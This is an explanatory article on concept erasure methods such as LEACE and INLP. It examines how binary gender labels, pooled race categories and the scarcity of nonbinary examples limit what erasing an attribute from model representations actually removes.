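# Choosing the categories in concept erasure: binary gender, race taxonomies and intersectional subgroups

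## What does concept erasure remove, and why does it need categories?

Concept erasure is a group of machine-learning techniques that edit the numbers inside an AI model so that a chosen attribute, such as gender or race, no longer shows in them. Researchers use it to keep a model from relying on a protected attribute, for example when the model ranks job applicants. They also use it to study how a model's behaviour changes when one kind of information is removed. Both uses require someone to first list the attribute's possible values, such as male and female, and label every example in a dataset with one of them. The edit then removes the differences between those categories, using no other information about gender or race.

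### Representations and the reasons for editing them

A language model turns each word or text into a representation, a list of numbers (a vector) that it uses in all its later calculations. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a well-known early example, which assigns 300 numbers to each of 3 million English words and terms. An algorithm learned these numbers from Google News articles, based on which words occur near each other, and words with similar meanings ended up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

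Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could do harm. Two computer science students, John and Mary, have pages on a university's website that differ only in the name. A search engine that uses the word vectors to judge relevance would rank John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science, because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names. The stereotypes in the vectors can be measured, and crowd workers agreed that they matched common ones.

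Newer models have longer vectors and compute them for whole passages. The models in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) use vectors of 768 to 5,376 numbers. Information about gender is spread over many of these numbers and overlaps with other things the vector encodes, such as a person's profession, so an edit aimed at gender can easily damage those too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a system that screens CVs. Because some professions are mostly male or mostly female, removing gender may make the system worse at recognising professions. This loss is collateral damage, and researchers judge erasure methods largely by how little of it they cause.

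### Where the labels enter

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) states the task in a form that later work has kept. Given a set of vectors x₁, x₂, …, each with a label z that takes one of k values, the aim is to find a function that changes the vectors so that nobody can predict z from them, while leaving them as useful as possible for other purposes. The category scheme, which consists of the number k and the meaning of each value, is an input, and the method does not check whether k is right.

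In practice, the labels come from whatever dataset is available. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) lists three standard benchmarks: Bias in Bios for gender, and two versions of a dataset named DIAL for race. Bias in Bios consists of short biographies, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 professions, and the profession is the information to preserve. Sometimes the labels are calculated. For their experiment on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues defined gender by the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They labeled the 7,500 words furthest to one side male-biased, the 7,500 furthest to the other side female-biased, and 7,500 words from the middle neutral.

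### Linear guardedness

Researchers test whether an attribute is still present in a set of representations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the vectors. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a prediction. If women make up 30 percent of a dataset, a probe can predict a 30 percent chance of "woman" for every example without using the vectors at all. Erasure achieves linear guardedness when no linear probe does better than this kind of constant guess.

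Belrose and colleagues (2023) made the definition exact in *LEACE*. They require that no linear probe have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty that grows as predictions move away from the truth, and the convex losses include those in common use. They proved that this requirement is met if and only if every category has the same average representation. Equivalently, every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with every category label Zᵢ, which is 1 for members of category i and 0 for everyone else.

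One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear probe's average output over a category equals its output at the category's average vector, and a convex penalty averaged over scattered outputs is never smaller than the penalty at their average. The probe would therefore do no worse if every member's vector were replaced by the category's average. When all the categories have the same average, this replacement gives every member the same prediction, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess.

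For the other direction, start from the best constant guess and ask whether a small change of weights would help. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, with pᵢ for the share of people in category i, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for that category is

pᵢ (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]),

where E[X] is the average over everybody and E[X | Z = i] the average over category i. If the two averages differ, the slope is not zero, and a small step downhill gives a linear probe that beats the constant guess. So guardedness forces the averages to be equal. The covariance between the representation and the label Zᵢ is the same expression with the opposite sign, which is why the covariance test and the test of averages always agree.

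The guarantee covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy, so a linear classifier may still tell the categories apart after erasure. Suppose everyone in category A sits at 0 on a line, while 90 percent of category B sits at 1 and 10 percent at −9. Both averages are 0, so linear guardedness holds, but if the categories are the same size, a cut-off set by hand at 0.5 sorts 95 percent of people correctly. A probe trained as usual, by minimising logistic loss, would never find that cut-off, because its loss is lowest when it makes the same prediction for everyone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes the same gap for scores that measure how well a probe ranks people.

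### The LEACE formula

Suppose an edit has the form r(x) = Ax + b, with a matrix A and a constant vector b. Write C for the table of covariances between coordinates and category labels. After the edit the covariances are AC, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when AC = 0. Many matrices satisfy this. The zero matrix does, and it sends every person to the same point and destroys everything. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the edit that moves the vectors least on average, measured by squared distance:

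r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all representations. The matrix W whitens the data, stretching and turning the cloud of points until it has the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. P projects the whitened vector onto the directions correlated with the labels (the span of WC). W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

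Belrose and colleagues illustrate the gain from whitening with four points in two dimensions. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) are labelled +1, and the points (1, 0) and (−1, −2) are labelled −1. The category averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate.

The obvious edit sets the second coordinate to zero. It moves two of the points by a distance of 2 and leaves the other two in place, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE does better because the two coordinates are correlated:

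1. Whitening turns the four points into the corners of a square. The point (1, 2) goes to about (0.45, 1.34), and the category averages go to about (−0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89).
2. Projection takes away each point's component along the line through those two averages. The point at (0.45, 1.34) moves to (0.89, 0.45).
3. Unwhitening carries that point back to (1, 1).

The whole edit replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first. The points labeled +1 move to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and so do the points labeled −1. Both categories now average (0, 0). Each point has moved a distance of 1, so the average squared change is 1 instead of 2.

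Belrose and colleagues also tested the method on the biographies using BERT, a language model from Google. Removing a single direction left logistic regression probes unable to recover gender better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession from the same vectors fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Across all professions, the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap grew back to 0.158. A gap can remain because the edit makes the average vectors for women and men equal over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each profession.

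### From one gender direction to a formula

The approach began with Bolukbasi and colleagues, who derived a gender direction from word pairs such as "she" and "he" and removed it from words they counted as gender-neutral, while leaving words such as "brother" alone. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked pairs with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the component of every vector along the classifier's weights, and repeats with a new classifier until none beats guessing the majority label. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, although a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) showed that INLP can remove more directions than necessary, and LEACE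 solved the linear problem with its formula a year later. Most of LEACE's successors change what the edit should achieve besides linear erasure. Holsteg and colleagues also require the edit to preserve covariance with a chosen task label. *MidSteer* (2026) extends the covariance condition from erasing concepts to steering what a model generates, and He and colleagues erase the attribute separately within each value of a task label. Avitan and colleagues target nonlinear probes, as does *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026).

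All these methods take the category labels as given. Akbari and colleagues even call erasers "unsupervised" if they need the sensitive labels but no task labels. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) similarly describes LEACE as removing linear information about "specified labels".

Concept erasure is commonly followed by retraining a linear classifier on the edited vectors. For this use, the labels matter more than the choice of linear erasure method. Holsteg et al. compared projections that send the same directions to zero but treat the remaining directions differently. They proved that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes identical predictions under all of them. LEACE and other linear methods with the same guarantee all zero out the directions in which the vectors covary with the labels, so the categories and the data determine what the classifier loses. He et al.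 confirmed this on hospital X-ray data, where replacing LEACE with Holsteg et al.'s method changed the results of retrained linear classifiers by at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of method still matters when the later layers of the model stay fixed, as they usually do in a large language model.

### Why fine categories protect coarse ones, and coarse ones do not protect fine ones

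Two category schemes for the same attribute often differ only in their level of detail. A form may offer "Asian" as one box, or separate boxes for Chinese, Indian, Hmong and so on. A simple rule links the two schemes.

Let a coarse category G consist of m fine categories, and let wⱼ be the share of G's members who belong to fine category j. The shares add up to 1, and the average representation of G is the weighted average

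E[X | G] = w₁ E[X | 1] + w₂ E[X | 2] + … + wₘ E[X | m].

If an eraser has made all the fine averages equal to μ, every weighted average of them is also μ. Linear guardedness then holds for G and for any other way of merging the fine categories, even one that nobody considered when fitting the eraser. The same result follows from the covariances. Each fine label has zero covariance with the representation, so the label for G, which is the sum of the fine labels merged into it, does too. The finer scheme usually requires a larger edit, which may have to remove up to one direction fewer than there are categories. The rule also covers combined attributes, since a scheme with categories such as "Black woman" is finer than one for race or gender alone.

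The converse fails, because fine averages can differ and still cancel. Suppose that half of the people labelled "Asian" belong to a group whose average representation is (0, 2), and half to a group whose average is (0, −2). Everyone else averages (0, 0). The average for "Asian" is then

0.5 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (0, −2) = (0, 0),

the same as for everyone else. Linear guardedness already holds for the coarse label, the covariances in C are all zero, and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. Yet the two groups lie four units apart. If members of each group scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a linear probe that looks only at the sign of the second coordinate tells the groups apart with about 98 percent accuracy. An auditor who tests the result with the coarse labels finds nothing wrong.

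Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in real data, but partial cancellation is enough to cause the problem. If the two groups, still equal in size, were at (1, 2) and (1, −2), "Asian" would average (1, 0), against (0, 0) for everyone else. LEACE would remove that difference by editing the first coordinate, but it would leave the second unchanged, so the two groups would remain four units apart. An eraser with a separate label for each group would remove both differences.

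Pooled averages hide such differences outside machine learning. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) compared the results of 19 Asian subgroups in introductory physics courses with those of students recorded simply as Asian. For 15 of the 19, the probability that their average on the end-of-course test differed from the pooled group's was above 0.95. The typical difference was equivalent to four or five weeks of learning in a 16-week course. The study covers test scores rather than model representations. Its pooled data come from before 2022 and its subgroup data from afterwards, so part of the difference may be due to the different years.

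Testing on finer labels than the ones used for fitting can catch the problem. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) gave algorithms the same data with one, two or more than ten labels for Asian and Pacific Islander people, and always compared the finest groups in the evaluation.

A study by He and colleagues shows cancellation in a real model, with a medical attribute in place of race. They took 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and used LEACE to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, while trying to preserve the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs usually go together. When they fitted and tested the eraser on the same vectors, linear guardedness held for the tube label across all patients. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear probe still did better than chance, scoring 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530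 in the other. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, so 0.5 is chance. These leaks are small, and a nonlinear probe finds much more, but they come from averaging over all patients, not from a flaw in the fit. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a dataset may be guarded for gender as a whole while a probe can still recover gender among the nurses in it.

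Erasing all four combinations of tube and diagnosis would close that leak, but by the coarse/fine rule it would also remove all linear information about the diagnosis. Finer labels therefore remove too much when someone wants to keep one of the attributes.

### When the population or the sample changes

The weights wⱼ in the formula are facts about a particular dataset. Return to the two groups at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and suppose that the people who later use the system are split 80 to 20 instead of half and half. Nothing about either group has changed, but the average for "Asian" is now

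0.8 × (0, 2) + 0.2 × (0, −2) = (0, 1.2),

while everyone else still averages (0, 0). A linear probe can now predict the coarse label, which is exactly what the eraser was supposed to prevent. An eraser fitted on the two groups separately would not have this weakness. It would have moved both to the same average as everyone else, and a mixture of identical averages stays the same in any proportion. It would fail only if the averages of the groups themselves moved.

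The category averages that LEACE makes equal shift at least a little from one sample to the next. A study by He and colleagues measured the effect on representations from four image models, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 in every case, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, the linear probe scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Avitan and colleagues also found that after LEACE, nonlinear probes beat the majority guess by about 19 percentage points, averaged over 13 language models and three attributes, one of them gender.

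The linear part of this leak depends on how much data is used to fit the eraser. According to He and colleagues, the squared distance that remains between the category averages on new data grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with the number of examples. This matters when choosing categories, because splitting a label leaves fewer examples for estimating each average. In the X-ray data, the version of LEACE that erases within each diagnosis had to estimate one of its directions from about 100 patients with a tube, in vectors of 768 numbers, and protection outside the fitting data was only approximate. The guarantee of linear guardedness covers only the examples used to fit the eraser, with the labels and proportions they had.

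## What does removing a male–female direction do to nonbinary people?

Most gender erasers learn from data with two labels, male and female. Nonbinary people, whose gender identities are not simply one or the other, are either missing from this data or given one of the two labels. The eraser makes the average vectors for men and women equal. It leaves in place anything else that distinguishes nonbinary people in the representation, unless that difference lies along the line between those two averages.

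### The 2016 method, step by step

The word-vector method of Bolukbasi and colleagues starts from ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. For each pair, the method subtracts the pair's average from both words, which leaves only the difference between them. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. A single direction, g, explained most of the variation, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction. "They", "person" and "nonbinary" are in none of the pairs, so these words do not affect g. The formulas also allow sets of three words, such as he, she and they, and more than one direction, but the paper's stated subject is female–male bias.

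The next step is to decide which words should lose their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the dictionary definitions of 26,377 common words for terms such as "female", "boy" and "husband", then checked the results by hand and kept 218 gender-specific words. Their list includes "he", "businesswoman" and "sperm", and also "deer" and "lion". They treated every other word as neutral and chose neutral when in doubt. "They", "person" and "nonbinary" are not on the list, so any of them in the vocabulary counts as neutral. A linear classifier trained on the list classifies the rest of the 3 million terms.

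The neutralise step removes each neutral word's component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g) g) / |w − (w·g) g|.

This step treats "they" like "nurse" or "shoes". The equalise step then adjusts male–female pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It averages the two words' coordinates outside g and places the words at equal distances on either side of zero along g. Because a neutral word now has no component along g, it is exactly as far from one member of the pair as from the other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues prove for every neutral word and every equalised pair.

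As a neutral word, "they" ends up equally far from "he" and "she". But the proof gives no guarantee about how far other neutral words are from "they". Take some invented vectors of length 1, with g as the first axis:

- he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and she = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- they = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- engineer = (0, 1, 0) and nurse = (0, 0.8, 0.6)

The similarity of two words is the dot product of their vectors. "Engineer" has a similarity of 0.8 to both "he" and "she", and "nurse" has 0.64 to both, as the method guarantees. But "they" has a similarity of 0.96 to "nurse" and only 0.6 to "engineer". The method does not correct this gap, even if it reflects a stereotype. Neutralising can also widen such gaps slightly. If "they" has no component along g and "nurse" has one of 0.3, removing that component and rescaling "nurse" to unit length raises their similarity by about 5 percent.

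Bolukbasi and colleagues' evaluation, like their method, treated gender as binary. They generated analogies for the pair she–he, none of which involved "they", and asked crowd workers which of the top 150 reflected stereotypes. The share judged stereotypical fell from 19 to 6 percent after the edit.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) still uses nine of the ten word pairs, leaving out Mary and John. It averages each word's vectors over 6,000 contexts to find a female–male direction in recent language models. In one of these models, Mistral-7B, two directions seemed to capture gender better than one, but both came from the same male–female pairs.

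### Three groups in two dimensions

The same thing happens with representations of people. Suppose that men average (1, 0), women (−1, 0) and nonbinary people (0, −2), and that each group scatters around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. LEACE fitted on men and women deletes the first coordinate. Men and women then both average (0, 0), while nonbinary people still average (0, −2).

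Removing the male–female direction lowers a linear probe's accuracy at telling men from women from 84 to 50 percent, which is chance for groups of equal size. Accuracy at telling nonbinary people from men falls only from 87 to 84 percent, because the distance between the two groups' averages shrinks only slightly, from 2.24 to 2. A probe that separates nonbinary people from everyone else using only the second coordinate works exactly as well as before.

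Even if the coordinates were correlated, LEACE would not merge the nonbinary average with the other two in this example. LEACE moves every vector parallel to the line between the two category averages, so only the first coordinate changes here. Correlation affects only how far each vector moves. If the first coordinate rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of the second, LEACE sends the nonbinary average to (−1, −2), which is 2.24 from the merged male and female averages instead of 2. All three averages would merge only if the nonbinary average already lay on the line through the other two.

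Some edits move people to the midpoint between men and women instead of deleting a coordinate, as in one experiment on hiring decisions. With m for the midpoint, such an edit is

x ← x − ((x − m)·g) g.

Removing the direction sets everyone's position along g to that of the midpoint between the male and female averages and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Shifting the example gives averages of (4, 1) for men, (2, 1) for women and (3, −1) for nonbinary people. The averages for men and women both move to their midpoint, (3, 1), while the nonbinary average stays at (3, −1), again a distance of 2 away. Another version shifts each group by a fixed amount, which in the original example is −1 for men and +1 for women along the first axis. This version defines no shift for nonbinary people. If the system treats them as women, their average moves to (1, −2), which is 2.24 from the merged average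 of men and women.

So far the eraser has seen no nonbinary people. In practice, a dataset with only two labels may contain some, and the outcome depends on how the labels divide them. If they make up 10 percent of each label, the average for "male" is

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, −2) = (0.9, −0.2),

and the average for "female" is (−0.9, −0.2). These still differ only in the first coordinate, so the eraser makes the same edit as before.

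Now suppose that all the nonbinary people carry the label "female" and make up 20 percent of it. The average for that label is

0.8 × (−1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, −2) = (−0.8, −0.4),

and its difference from the male average is (1.8, 0.4). Assume that the dataset as a whole varies equally in every direction, so that LEACE simply deletes the component along this tilted line. The two labels then have equal averages, and an audit with those labels finds nothing. But the women under the "female" label no longer coincide with the men. They sit slightly to one side, and the nonbinary people cancel them out.

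| Edit | Men to women | Nonbinary people to men | Nonbinary people to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Fitted without nonbinary people, or with them split evenly | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fitted with all of them labelled female | 0.43 | 1.74 | 2.17 |

Labelling everyone female or male therefore does not extend the protection to nonbinary people, and it can weaken the protection for women and men. How much it weakens depends on how many nonbinary people there are. If they were 2 percent of the people labelled female, women and men would end up only 0.04 apart.

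### Neutral as a midpoint

In the example, nonbinary people had a first coordinate of 0 before the edit, so they were already neutral by the standard of Bolukbasi and colleagues. That standard, direct bias, averages the size of the component along the male–female direction g over all neutral words. A word with no component along g adds nothing to the average, whatever its distance from "they". "Neutral" in this work means halfway between male and female, not the position of a person who is neither or of a text that gives no gender.

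Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) apply the same definition to language models in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They asked eight models to name the gender in a sentence and counted a prompt as neutral if the probabilities of a female and a male answer differed by at most 0.05. They used the neutral prompts as the zero point for a female–male direction, then removed each input's component along that direction. Their bias score, the typical size of the difference between the two probabilities, fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in the model with the best result and from 0.65 to 0.32 in another.

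In one of their further tests, Cyberey and colleagues let the model fill a gap with a male, female or gender-neutral pronoun, but they calculate the score as the probability of the female pronoun minus that of the male one. A model that gives 45 percent to "he", 45 percent to "she" and 10 percent to "they" therefore scores 0, the same as a model that gives them 5, 5 and 90 percent. They acknowledge that gender can have several dimensions and say they assume a single one for simplicity.

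A midpoint is a reasonable target when the harm is unequal treatment of men and women, which most of these studies set out to address. But describing the result as free of gender is problematic. Ravfogel and colleagues point out in the ethics statement of their 2022 paper that their experiments remove binary gender information, although gender is not binary.

### Clusters that survive the projection

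Removing one direction did not fully remove even the male–female difference. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took word vectors edited by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and selected the 500 words that had been most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased before the edit, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering algorithm, given no gender labels, sorted the edited vectors into two groups that matched the original bias with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy on the edited vectors, compared with 98.3 percent on the originals.

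This happens because removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that a classifier for CVs could learn to favour men from such neighbours. They tested only words with a male or female bias, so their results don't measure the effect on nonbinary people. But the cause is the same as in the example, where nonbinary people stayed at a distance of 2 because the edit did not change information outside the deleted direction.

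INLP and LEACE stop linear probes from recovering gender, but not nonlinear ones. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a probe still recovered gender from word vectors with 96.3 percent accuracy after LEACE. Two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, reduced this to 52.7 and 53.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They also did more damage to other information. The score on a word similarity test fell from 0.70 to 0.57 with FaRM and 0.58 with KRaM, but only to 0.69 with LEACE. The paper also tests a three-way gender label, which a probe recovered with 81.1 percent accuracy after LEACE, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. However, a third class does not necessarily represent nonbinary gender. In the word dataset that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues built in 2020, it consists of words from the middle of the he–she line.

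An edit can also switch the gender a model favors while leaving the original gender easy to recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested methods for making this switch in the language model Llama-2-7B. Adding a fixed vector made the model prefer the target gender in 92.6 percent of cases, but new probes then recovered the original gender with 99.3 percent accuracy, up from 78.1 percent without any edit. The paper's own nonlinear method reduced the probes' accuracy to 63.3 percent, while accuracy at recovering the person's profession fell from 56.2 to 49.5 percent. The test covers only switches between male and female.

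### Before-and-after tests with gender-neutral words

The three-group example shows what must happen if the averages are arranged in that way, but not how a real model arranges them. A direct test would probe the representations of texts about nonbinary people, or texts with singular "they", before and after applying a male–female eraser such as INLP or LEACE. No such test seems to have been published. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which proposes a single-projection eraser, recommends that evaluations examine nonbinary references and notes how little was known about how language models represent them.

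The oldest evidence predates the 2016 method. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained word vectors on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers and removed the he–she and man–woman differences from every word. "He" then became the nearest word to "she", and "guy" rose from 1,826th nearest to about sixth. "They" was not among the 20 words nearest to "she" before or after the removal. This is a weak test of the effect on nonbinary people, since "they" in such reviews may well refer to several people.

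In word vectors, the gap between nonbinary and binary terms can be much larger than the gap an eraser closes. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) measured similarities in vectors trained on English Wikipedia. "Doctor" had a similarity of 0.809 to "man", 0.791 to "woman" and 0.037 to "nonbinary". Making "man" and "woman" equal would remove a difference of 0.018 but leave a gap of about 0.76 between them and "nonbinary". Much of that gap probably comes from how rarely "nonbinary" appears in the text, but it would still affect a system that uses the vectors.

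The same paper tried to find one direction for all genders by applying Bolukbasi and colleagues' technique to binary words, to nonbinary pronouns and to both together. The combined direction had a cosine distance of 1.48 from the binary one and 1.93 from the nonbinary one. The paper concludes that the combined direction is closer to binary gender, but this is doubtful because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. A distance of 1.93 means a cosine of −0.93, so the combined and nonbinary directions lie on almost the same line. The combined and binary directions have a cosine of only −0.48, so deleting the combined direction would leave about 88 percent of the length of the binary one. The paper also suggests that the combined direction may mostly separate common words from rare ones, which fits these numbers well.

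Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a before-and-after test, although neither uses a concept eraser. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) tested five search models on 118 queries for which gender should not matter, using a male, a female and a neutral version of each document. Chen and colleagues located the few components that carried most of the gender signal and replaced their outputs with average values. The differences in relevance scores shrank for all three comparisons, most of all between the male and female versions. But where a neutral version differed most from a gendered one, the edit did not reduce the gap. Chen and colleagues trace this to cases in which the neutral word also appears in the query, such as "partner" in a question about a partner's height. The same components also match words in the document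 to words in the query, so part of the gap comes from ordinary relevance.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) searched two language models for neurons that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. The models were asked to rewrite sentences in neutral form, first normally and then with the masculine and feminine neurons switched off. The table shows the change in each kind of word as a share of all words produced, in percentage points, for a larger and a smaller set of sentences.

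| Model and test set | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, larger set | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5, smaller set | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, larger set | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, smaller set | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neutral words became more common in one case out of four, by about one word in 450. They should have become more common in all four if neutral language were just what remains once masculine and feminine signals are gone. However, the prompt already asked for neutral wording, which left little room for improvement, and You et al. suspect that the smaller set had too few examples to identify the right neurons. Their neutral words also include "person" and "individual", which can refer to anyone.

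Studies of coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, use a design that would be better for testing erasers. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) tests the same texts with different kinds of pronouns. It also replaces gendered nouns with neutral ones and anonymises names, so that other clues to gender do not affect the comparison between gendered and gender-neutral pronouns. *Adapting Coreference Resolution for Processing Violent Death Narratives* (2021) tested a system before and after retraining it on texts in which some pronouns had been replaced with neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "ze". The gap in recall (the share of correct links that the system finds) between "he" or "she" and neopronouns fell from 12 to 3 percentage points. The improvement came from adding nonbinary language to the training data, which a male–female eraser does not do.

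## Can nonbinary gender be added as a further category?

The obvious fix is to give the eraser a third label, nonbinary, alongside male and female. LEACE then removes up to two directions instead of one. In the earlier example, it would delete both coordinates, so nonbinary people would no longer remain at a distance of 2.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* shows that an eraser can handle three gender classes. After erasure with the paper's method, a neural network's accuracy at sorting word vectors into the three classes fell from 100 to 36.3 percent, close to chance. But the third class consists of neutral words, which are easy to collect by the thousand, while texts about nonbinary people are much harder to find.

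### Finding enough examples

To erase a third category, LEACE needs its average vector, and a handful of examples gives a poor estimate. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) collected biographies written with "they", "xe" or "hir", using the same search pattern as Bias in Bios. Because "they" often refers to several people, the researchers checked a sample of 2,000 "they" biographies by hand. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 biographies of individuals. It had 21, compared with 10,677 that use "she". The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if both groups vary equally, the error for the group of 21 would typically be more than 22 times as large as for the "she" group.

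Nonbinary labels are also rare in image data. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used an image-reading model to label the people in generated pictures as female, male, nonbinary or unclear. The model labelled 332 of 5,675,715 people as nonbinary, about 1 in 17,000, too few to analyse. These labels are also guesses from appearance, so even a larger number would not show how nonbinary people differ from others.

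Researchers rarely collect nonbinary gender labels themselves. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on search and recommendation systems, counted 62 papers that coded gender as binary and 11 that went beyond two categories. Six of the 11 added groups such as "unisex" or "mixed-gender", and none of the 11 had a classification that affirmed nonbinary identities.

Some researchers say they left nonbinary people out because there were too few for a statistically significant result. *The Nonbinary Fraction* (2019), a paper on gender equity in astronomy, objects to using statistical significance to decide who counts. This is a good argument against leaving people out of a report, but an eraser still needs enough examples to estimate the group's average well. If the estimate is bad, the eraser removes a partly random direction, which damages other information and leaves much of the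 real difference in place.

### What Dev and colleagues found in 2021

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, by Sunipa Dev and colleagues, was an early attempt to document the problem in language models. They surveyed 19 nonbinary people who were familiar with AI. The respondents tried software that finds names in a text, software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and translation software. For each kind, more than 84 percent could think of undesirable outcomes for nonbinary people, such as being called "he" or "she" against their wishes. These percentages are weak evidence about nonbinary people in general, because all but two respondents were white and the survey's main aim was to test the questionnaire.

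Dev and colleagues use "erasure" in a different sense from concept erasure. They mean invalidating or obscuring nonbinary identities and, as *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes, spreading stereotypes about nonbinary communities.

They also counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021. "He" appeared over 15 million times, "she" 4.8 million times and "they" 4.9 million times, but "ze" appeared only 7,400 times, "xe" 4,500 times and "ey" 2,900 times. Many uses of "they" were plural. "Xe" was mostly the name of an organisation, and "ze" was mostly a Polish word. In word vectors trained on this text, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "her" and "woman", while those of "xe" were "xa", "gtx", "xf", "tl" and "py". An eraser that used these neopronouns as its third label would therefore have removed traces of acronyms and Polish instead of traces of nonbinary gender.

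BERT did little better. Dev and colleagues had it predict the pronoun that begins the next sentence after examples such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment". Its first choice was correct in 86.1 percent of cases for "he", 78.5 percent for "she", 52.1 percent for "they" and none for "xe" or "ze". Part of the gap may arise because the sample's second sentence continues with "was", which does not agree with "they", and because BERT's vocabulary did not contain "xe" or "ze" as whole words.

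### What newer language models do with "they" and neopronouns

Language models have since become much better at using "they" and neopronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated a test from *MISGENDERED* (2023), which states a person's pronouns and leaves a gap for the model to fill in the next sentence. In the original study, models given no worked examples chose the correct form in 75.9 percent of cases for "he" and "she", 31.0 percent for "they" and 7.6 percent for neopronouns. In July 2025, GPT-4o scored 98.2 percent on "they" and at least 95.3 percent on each of eight sets of neopronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 99.1 percent on "they" and at least 92.9 percent on each neopronoun set. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 24.0 percent on "they" and 21.0 percent on "he", so its problem was with the task itself. With a few examples, it reached 99.7 percent on "they".

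The prompt lists all the correct forms, so a high score shows that a model can put a rare pronoun in the right place. The score doesn't measure how the model represents nonbinary people, which is what matters for an eraser.

Language models can also usually tell whom "they" refers to, which would help more directly with labelling. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and language models whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, any person of a given kind or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for a majority vote of 48 people. It was weakest on "they" for a specific person, though no worse than the better human annotators. A model could therefore do much of the sorting that researchers did by hand for the 2,000 biographies.

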